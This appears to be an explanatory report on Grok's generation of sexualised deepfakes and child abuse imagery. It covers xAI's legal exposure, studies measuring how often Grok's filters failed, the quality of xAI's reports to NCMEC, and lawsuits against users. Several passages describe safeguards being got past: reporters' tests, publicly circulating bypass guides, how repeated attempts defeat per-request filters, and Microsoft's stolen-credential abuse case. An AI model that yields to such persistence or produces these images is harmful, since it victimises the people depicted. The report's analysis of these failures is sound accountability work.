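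That defence is aimed at data-protection law, which places the main duties on whoever decides why and how personal data is used. If the user decides, xAI can argue that most of the duties are the user's. But more than one party can decide. A user chooses the photograph and the request, while xAI sets the limits on what Grok will do with a face.

The claim for misuse of private information is more ambitious, because a fake picture reveals no true fact about her body. But English judges have held that information can be private even if it is false. No British court appears to have previously decided whether an AI developer is liable for an image that a user requested, so the case matters to many people besides the claimant.

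### Does it help xAI to blame the user?

It helps very little against most of these demands, but the answer differs with the duty.

| Duty | Where it comes from | Does blaming the user help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent such images | The Dutch order; Minnesota's law; British and EU platform rules | Only as evidence that the safeguards were good |
| Remove them | The Online Safety Act; the US Take It Down Act | No |
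| Report them | US federal law on CSAM | No, though a report is itself a way of pointing to the user |
| Compensate victims | Asato's claim; victims' suits under Minnesota's law; the private US class actions | Sometimes, and it may reduce what xAI pays |

A duty to prevent misuse assumes that somebody will attempt it, so blaming bad users can't be a complete defense. xAI can argue that its safeguards were good and that a particular user got past them anyway. That might be enough under the British and EU rules, which require proportionate measures rather than perfect ones. Minnesota's law, as xAI reads it, doesn't allow that defense. This is the main difference between the regimes, and xAI has a better case for changing Minnesota's approach than for avoiding the British and EU rules.

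A service's duties to remove an image and to report CSAM depend on what it knows, regardless of who made the image. The duty to remove falls mainly on X, because an image that stays in a user's private Grok account is not on public display.

The argument could reduce the compensation xAI owes, since a court may make the user bear part of the loss. Virginia and Oregon's main accusation, that xAI described its own safeguards falsely, fits none of the four duties, and Harwood and Bloodworth had nothing to do with those descriptions.

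## How well did Grok's safeguards and xAI's reporting to police work?

Grok's safeguards against sexual images of adults were weak for much of the time that Harwood allegedly used it. When reporters tested them in early 2026, Grok complied with most requests, so users did not have to try hard to get such images. There is less evidence about images of children, but enough to show that the safeguards sometimes failed. xAI's reports to NCMEC were at first mostly useless to police in 2025 but became much better in 2026. xAI does not appear to have published how many forbidden requests Grok blocked and how many it let through, which would settle how well the safeguards worked.

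### What a provider can do

The victims' lawyers list the main protections, including cleaning the training data and filtering requests and finished images. A provider can also check uploaded photographs, verify users' ages, watch for repeated violations and ban offenders. Amazon (2026) told the Senate that it had joined a set of industry principles in 2024 for developing, deploying and maintaining AI models.

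Many companies also use hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets software recognise a known abuse image without anyone having to look at it again. NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. X says it finds most CSAM on its network automatically with such technology. Hash matching is little help with Grok, because neither an ordinary family photograph nor a picture Grok has just made is on the list of known abuse images. xAI has the harder task of judging new images by their content.

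### Three million images in eleven days

The best-known measurement is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which randomly sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that the centre classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised and judged that 101 of those probably showed children. At those rates, the 4.6 million images would include about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

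Because the random sample is so large, the first estimate has a 95% margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 pictures, and its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes in judging the pictures could matter more than chance. If the centre had mistaken one in 200 of the sexualised adults for a child, those errors would make up about 64 of the 101. It could also have missed some children. Engadget reported that the centre used an AI tool to find the sexualised images, while a spokesperson told South West Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that the sample was "manually reviewed". Both may be true if people checked the images the software had flagged.

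The centre's broad definition covered photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The centre did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted that the study gave no figure for how many images lacked the subject's consent. The three million figure would therefore include images that were not safeguard failures, such as a woman's edit of her own holiday picture, and the 23,000 figure is not a count of CSAM.

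xAI sent AFP its usual automatic reply, and X did not immediately comment. Neither appears to have published figures of its own. Musk has a long-running quarrel with the centre, which he sued in 2023 over how it collected data from X. A court dismissed that suit, and his appeal was pending in January.

The centre is a critic of X, so independent counts are useful. Conger and colleagues reached their lower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women by running two AI models on 525,000 of Grok's images and checking a selection by hand. Their estimate is lower partly because they counted only women. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found that 55% of Grok's images of people showed someone in minimal clothing and that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, though the 2% includes fully clothed people. The three studies used different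 definitions, but all indicate that Grok was making sexualised images on a very large scale.

The centre also found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, a week after the sample ended. Engadget reported that others could still be opened through a direct link after the post was gone. This reflects worse on X than the totals do, because by then the company had been promising for almost two weeks to remove illegal material.

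Belanger compared the centre's estimate with X's own reporting. X reported 686,176 instances of CSAM to NCMEC in 2024, or about 57,000 a month. At its January pace, Grok might have made more than 62,000 sexualised images of children in a month. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but sexualised images of children are a much broader category than CSAM.

### Tests after the January limits

After X announced its restrictions in mid-January, nine reporters tested whether Grok would still sexualise people. It sometimes did so even when they said the person had not consented, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to a summary by Particle.news, *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. Systems from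 OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

The failure rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the drop could easily be due to chance. The reporters were looking for failures, so their rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would get such a picture. The comparison with other companies is more informative, and suggests that refusing these requests was technically possible and that xAI had not managed it.

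Other checks that month reached similar conclusions:

- A think tank found that an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content it examined showed nudity or sexual activity, reported Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. Much of it may have been lawful adult material.
- Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17. It criticised both the age checks and the moderation, and rated the overall risk "unacceptable".
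- The Guardian found that Grok still responded to requests to undress women in photographs, South West Londoner reported.

AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* reported that harmful capabilities remained available on Grok's own website while European regulators concentrated on X.

In the most detailed recent check, in June 2026, Wired found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Some looked like photographs and others were stylised. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that guides to getting around Grok's limits were circulating publicly. After Wired asked about the material, some of it became unavailable and X deleted some posts, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

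Wired showed that five months of fixes had not solved the problem, but it found dozens of images out of an unknown total, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Some of the images may also have been made before the fixes. That spring, Canada's privacy commissioner wrote in preliminary findings that there was no evidence yet that xAI's new limits worked. NPR's July test is more recent, but the error NPR got from the free version of Grok reveals little about the filters, because only paying subscribers could generate images by then.

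On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk and his companies, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state and that the companies ignored warnings from staff (Vikram, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*). If the state can produce those warnings, they would be better evidence of what xAI knew about its safeguards than any outside test.

### The weeks of Harwood's alleged use

The period of Harwood's alleged uploads overlaps with the centre's sample and Reuters' tests, but nobody appears to have measured Grok's safeguards during the first three weeks. For the rest of the period, the evidence indicates that the safeguards against sexual images of adults were not sound. Reuters' reporters got past them most of the time, without the months that an offender could spend trying.

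It is less certain how well the safeguards worked for images of children. Outsiders could not safely test them directly, because trying to make CSAM can be a crime even for a researcher. The 101 pictures in the centre's sample show that Grok sometimes sexualised children on the public account, where xAI could see the results. On 7 January the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported that the British group's researchers had seen people on a dark-web forum sharing criminal images of girls that the users said they had made with Grok. Claims by anonymous offenders are unreliable, but this one is consistent with xAI's own allegation that Harwood obtained CSAM during those weeks.

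xAI's account of repeated refusals could be accurate and still describe a weak system. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times then has about a 65% chance of at least one success. A filter on single requests will therefore usually lose to persistence, even if it is fairly good.

Account controls can count refusals and lock an account after a few. If Grok kept refusing Harwood over ten weeks, either no system counted the refusals or the count didn't lead to timely action. Using two accounts would have made the pattern harder to see, but each account would still have had its own record.

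The Washington Times (2026) reported that police had found predators using other tools, from small platforms to Stable Diffusion. Better safeguards at xAI might only have sent a determined offender to other software.

### What 244 arrests can show

xAI's complaint against Harwood also cites the company's enforcement record. In 2026 alone, xAI says, it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which resulted in at least 244 arrests, according to Riverfront Times. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, or 0.3%.

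The ratio is low, but it is about seven times X's. X's head of safety said that 309 of the 686,176 reports it made in 2024 led to arrests, or less than 0.05%, Ars Technica reported. The two ratios are hard to compare because X mostly found known files that people had shared, perhaps in many countries, and the companies may count arrests differently.

An arrest rate cannot measure prevention, because it leaves out the images that Grok never made. If better filters halved the number of offenders, reports and arrests might both halve, leaving the rate unchanged. The published totals also do not separate people whose requests Grok refused from people who obtained images, so they do not show how often the safeguards worked or failed.

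The ratio also doesn't measure the quality of the reports. Investigations take months, so many of the 2026 reports could not have led to an arrest by July. NCMEC says 77% of the reports it received in 2025 involved users outside the United States, where the company may never learn what happened. Several reports can also concern the same person or file, as OpenAI explains in its own figures, and xAI made about 1.4 reports for each suspended account.

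The number of reports is also uncertain. xAI executive Fernández (2026) wrote to the Senate on 22 April that the company had already sent over 127,000 reports that year, but the complaint, filed twelve weeks later, gave a total of 73,604. A running total cannot fall, so the two figures must count different things. The larger one may include reports that xAI resent with more information, or the smaller one may leave out some types of report. xAI does not appear to have explained the difference. With the April figure, the arrest rate would be below 0.2%.

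### Reports that police could not use

NCMEC's assessment is a better measure of xAI's reporting than the arrest rate. More than 90% of xAI's 135,000 reports in 2025 were at first unusable because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Sending such reports was probably lawful, because the reporting law does not require companies to send "timely, substantive, consistent information", as Coffren (2025) put it in testimony for NCMEC.

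Fernández and the committee give different accounts of how xAI's reports were fixed. Fernández wrote that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting after NCMEC complained in late 2025. The committee said NCMEC met xAI's staff, made no progress and had to take the matter to X Corp., which intervened. Both agree that the reports improved. Fernández wrote that by 10 January xAI had resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users with more complete information, and that every report in 2026 included the user's internet address and session data, plus names and contact details where xAI had them.

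NCMEC confirmed that xAI's reports improved in early 2026. In August it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that most reports now included a location and that xAI also sent the user's image requests where relevant. The committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) credits its chairman's inquiry for the improvements, but the inquiry began in April, after the main fix. It may have prompted xAI to add users' requests, which the company's April letter did not mention.

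Other AI companies had similar or worse problems. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but Amazon sent 1.1 million of them after scanning training data, and later found that 99.6% of its reports were false alarms. OpenAI's reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. NCMEC lists xAI, but not OpenAI, among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence occurred.

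| Company | Reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Could police use them? |
|---|---:|---|
| Amazon AI Services | About 1.1 million | No, none had location or suspect information |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | Mostly not until xAI sent them again |
| OpenAI | 75,027 in the first half | Not on NCMEC's list of companies with poor location data |
| Invoke AI | 2,838 | No, none had usable location information |

These totals do not show which companies' tools made the most abuse possible. Excluding Amazon, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of users possessing, making or trying to make CSAM with AI. Most of those involved users altering an existing abuse file. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the reporting form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons. Companies also fail to label many AI-made files. NCMEC's *Generative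 AI (GAI)* reports that companies labelled about 11,000 files as AI-made from 2023 to 2025, while NCMEC's own staff identified 158,000.

### The report with one photograph

The most serious allegation about xAI's cooperation with police comes from the Wyoming plaintiff, whose relative allegedly used Grok on a photograph of her as a child. According to Deepfake Watch, the amended complaint alleges that xAI sent NCMEC a single report with only the original, innocent photograph attached, then did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the user's internet address.

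If xAI sent the report in 2025, before it rebuilt its system, the missing user data would fit NCMEC's criticism. Leaving out the generated images would be a separate failure, because xAI should have had them and police cannot tell from an innocent photograph that a crime has taken place.

Deepfake Watch adds that the address data would have identified the man "instantly", which is an overstatement. An internet address usually identifies a connection, and police then have to ask the internet provider which customer was using it. Police eventually found and charged him, but a delay could have given him more time to trade the images.

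Fernández's letter says the company keeps user data for 12 months and helps investigators who use "appropriate legal process", meaning a subpoena, warrant or similar order. The public accounts do not say whether the investigators had such an order, and xAI might argue that they asked informally. If they did have one, ignoring it would be much harder to defend than sending a report with little detail. Any such order and xAI's reply should be in the investigators' files.

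## Have AI companies sued users before, and does it deter abuse?

Nineteen months before xAI sued Harwood, Microsoft sued people for allegedly making sexual images with its AI service, but it said they had gained access with stolen credentials. Harwood appears to be the first ordinary account holder whom an AI company has sued over images he allegedly made. Such suits probably don't deter many others. Research suggests that offenders respond mainly to the chance of being caught, and xAI sued both men only after police had arrested them.

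### What was new about the Harwood suit

Reuters called the case one of the first of its kind. Tech Brew said it was "likely the first time" an AI lab had sued a user over how they used its product. The Next Web understood it to be the first lawsuit by an AI company over its own system's output.

xAI had already sued St. Clair in January, so Harwood was not the first person it sued under its terms of service. But xAI accused her of suing in the wrong place, not of making images.

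Microsoft's case is stronger evidence against the claim because some of its defendants were end users who allegedly made non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The Next Web's version is still defensible because OpenAI developed the image generator and Microsoft only sold access to it. More importantly, the defendants weren't Microsoft's customers.

Masnick went further in Techdirt, writing that he could not recall any platform suing a user for using its own tools. In at least one close example outside AI, the streaming site Twitch sued two users in 2021, accusing them of breaking its terms with "hate raids" that flooded other people's chats with racist and homophobic abuse.

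The lawsuit therefore seems new in a fairly narrow way. An AI developer sued a person with his own accounts over images he allegedly got by typing requests into the product, and asked him to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims might bring against the company. That request for payment is the most unusual part, and neither Microsoft nor Meta is reported to have made one like it.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

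In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, alleging that they used credentials stolen from its customers to enter its Azure OpenAI Service and make thousands of harmful images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It described a network in which some people wrote the tools, others sold access, and end users made the images.

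Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) also covers seven end users whose real names the company did not know. Four allegedly made non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three allegedly gained unauthorized access but did not make anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft sued them too because its case is based on the unauthorized access.

Microsoft's seven claims rest on hacking, copyright, trademark and racketeering law, and on interference with its computers and its customers' contracts. The trademark claim arises because the images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source. None of the claims is for breach of Microsoft's terms.

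Microsoft wants damages and an injunction. Under some of these laws, it can recover money without proving its losses, a requirement that makes xAI's contract claim difficult. One copyright provision allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing a technical protection, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 such acts. That claim alone could bring between $500,000 and $6.25 million, though Microsoft may have trouble collecting it from people in Iran or Vietnam.

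Microsoft got its most useful remedy within weeks. A judge let it seize a website that the company called instrumental to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists its cases through June 2026, includes no final judgment or award of damages.

Microsoft had also dealt with much of the problem before it sued. The company says the abuse with stolen credentials ran from July to September 2024 and would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced the credentials. But it also says the group continued parts of the scheme until at least January 2025, so the seizure may have helped curb the abuse too.

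Microsoft dropped its claims against a defendant it had identified in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, while xAI sued Harwood as he awaited trial. Microsoft had more reason for caution because its suspects had not been publicly charged, whereas South Carolina had announced Harwood's arrest four months before xAI sued.

### Meta's suit against an app maker

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, whose apps let people make nude images of others without their consent. The lawsuit aimed to stop the company from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps* (2025).

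Meta accused Joy Timeline of breaking its advertising rules and repeatedly trying to evade its review of new ads, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta files lawsuit against AI firm behind fake nonconsensual nude images* (2025) reported. In its complaint, filed in Hong Kong's district court, Meta counted more than 87,000 ads that broke the rules. No judgment appears to have been reported.

This case resembles xAI's in two ways. Joy Timeline was a customer, and Meta sued it for breaking the rules that customers accept. Meta was also being criticized at the time for failing to keep such ads off its platforms, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*. Meta had run 87,000 of these ads, presumably for money, and had to explain why its review let them through, much as xAI has to explain its filters.

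But Meta's suit was about advertising for someone else's product, and Meta's AI did not make the images. The suit is therefore little help in deciding who should be responsible for what an image generator makes.

### Account holders, intruders and businesses

A court order can do more against an intruder or a business than against one account holder:

| | Harwood | Microsoft's defendants | Joy Timeline |
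|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged way in | Opened accounts under false names | Used customers' stolen credentials | Bought advertising |
| What the company could do without a court | Close the accounts and improve the filters | Cancel the credentials | Reject the ads |
| What a court could add | Money, and a ban backed by penalties | Seizure of the group's website | An order against the firm behind the ads |
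| Who would be affected | One user | The sellers and the people they supplied | The app's maker and its potential customers |

Microsoft could not have seized someone else's website on its own, and the seizure may have affected many people at once. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one service selling stolen access had more than 3,500 users. That number is unverified, but even 350 users would make the operator a far more useful target than any single customer.

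An intruder is also easier to blame. Microsoft can say that it never agreed to serve the people it sued and that they used purpose-built software to defeat its protections, whereas xAI did agree to serve Harwood. His alleged use of false identities makes him slightly more like the intruders, but it is still very different from stealing a paying customer's access.

### The case for suing users

xAI argues that account bans and reports to the authorities are sometimes not enough. Its complaint, as Techdirt quotes it, promises "civil accountability against bad actors who abuse its tool to harm others".

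This argument is strongest where criminal law has gaps, as with sexual deepfakes of adults that users keep private. A company could therefore sue for breach of contract when prosecutors cannot bring charges or do not have time to. So far, though, xAI has brought such suits against two men who already face serious charges.

A second argument is that suing users warns others. Microsoft said it was suing to "deter others" and hoped to set a precedent. xAI's reported statements are less explicit, but its complaint opens with Musk's warning about consequences, so it is clearly meant for a wider audience than Harwood. Tech Brew saw the suit as a way for xAI to show that it was acting on the problem, and thought a win could establish that users are responsible for what they do with an AI product's built-in features.

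Third, xAI wants the person who allegedly caused a lawsuit to pay for it, which is reasonable even if Texas law and the defendants' finances make it hard to achieve.

### The case against

Several critics think xAI is suing users to improve its own position. The Next Web wrote that the suit "produces a defendant who is not xAI" while courts and prosecutors elsewhere consider whether the company is to blame. Deepfake Watch called Harwood an ideal test case because he is "impossible to root for", and argued that focusing on him will distract people from Grok. Masnick compared xAI to a guilty person who joins the search for the culprit.

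Deepfake Watch also doubts that the timing was a coincidence, since xAI sued a week after the teenagers' lawyers expanded their class action. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because xAI had been in trouble over Grok since January and almost any date would have followed some bad news.

The broader criticism is fair about public attention, but it should matter less in court. The judges in the victims' cases will still examine how xAI built Grok, despite the company's suits against users.

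Both defendants could go to prison for years, which makes a civil judgment a minor threat, and neither is likely to be able to pay xAI's legal fees. If xAI spends more on suing them than it recovers, the suits make sense only as a warning or as publicity.

The suits also do not change Grok. The Next Web mainly objects that they leave open whether a company should release an image model that "a persistent amateur" can prompt to make such material. xAI can reply that it can sue offenders while improving its filters. Microsoft did something similar when it cancelled the stolen credentials and then sued. That cancellation protected Microsoft from anyone holding the credentials, but a judgment against Harwood would not stop another user from rewording a refused request.

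### What deters offenders

Criminologists have found that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that likely arrest deters crime than that severe sentences do.

xAI's suits mostly add severity. It is hard to imagine someone who would risk decades in prison but be put off by a bill for legal fees. The suits did not make it likelier that police would catch either man, because police already had.

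The risk of a lawsuit is also tiny. By xAI's July figures, its reports had led to about one arrest for every 214 accounts it suspended in 2026. Its two suits over alleged CSAM amount to one suit for every 26,000 suspended accounts. The comparison is rough, because xAI suspends accounts for other reasons and one person can have several. Still, a rational offender would worry far more about being arrested than about being sued by xAI.

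Warnings can deter people when they appear at the right moment. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues in Australia set up a website that seemed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which features young-looking adults, and showed warnings to some visitors at random. They reported in 2022 that men who saw a message about the law or the police were less likely to continue than men who saw none. Pornhub's British site showed a warning and a chatbot when someone searched for CSAM. A 2024 University of Tasmania evaluation found no further CSAM searches in 82% of the sessions that triggered the warning once, though some of those people would have stopped anyway.

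These experiments tested brief messages that interrupted people who were about to act. Potential offenders would hear about a lawsuit through the news, if at all, and perhaps months before they act. Musk's warning in January was very public, and Harwood allegedly kept uploading photographs for more than six weeks after it. One case is weak evidence, and he may never have seen the post. But xAI could apply the research more directly by telling users, whenever Grok refuses such a request, that it reports offenders and that reports have led to arrests.

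It is uncertain how well such messages would work on determined offenders. The Australian experiment involved men looking for legal pornography, who may be easier to discourage than someone who has spent weeks trying to get around a filter.

Some evidence on civil suits against ordinary internet users comes from a very different field, music sharing. The US record industry began suing people for sharing music online in 2003 and eventually sued tens of thousands. *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (2006), by Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues, tracked more than 2,000 file-sharers and found that they shared less after the legal threats, but that plenty of music remained available. So civil suits can change behaviour, at least when there are many of them and defendants have little else to fear. Neither condition holds for CSAM, because xAI has brought only two suits and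 offenders already risk prison. The music cases are a better guide to what might happen if xAI sued large numbers of people who make deepfakes of adults.

The only direct evidence on deterrence in an AI case comes from Microsoft. After it seized the website, members of the group speculated online about the consequences and blamed one another. Microsoft described this as a "powerful deterrent impact". The reaction suggests that they were frightened, but it does not show that they made fewer images. Some responded by publishing personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

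Microsoft also says that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it acted against a Vietnamese group that sold fake accounts. The drop came from better detection and the seizure of the group's infrastructure. These measures probably worked more by making abuse harder than by frightening people, and xAI's suits against individual users do not make abuse harder.

Offenders can also move to another tool. Stricter filters might have deterred the relative accused in the Wyoming case, who found Grok more responsive than other models, according to Michigan Public (2026). But if he had switched to an open-weight model, there would have been no account to suspend and no company to report him.
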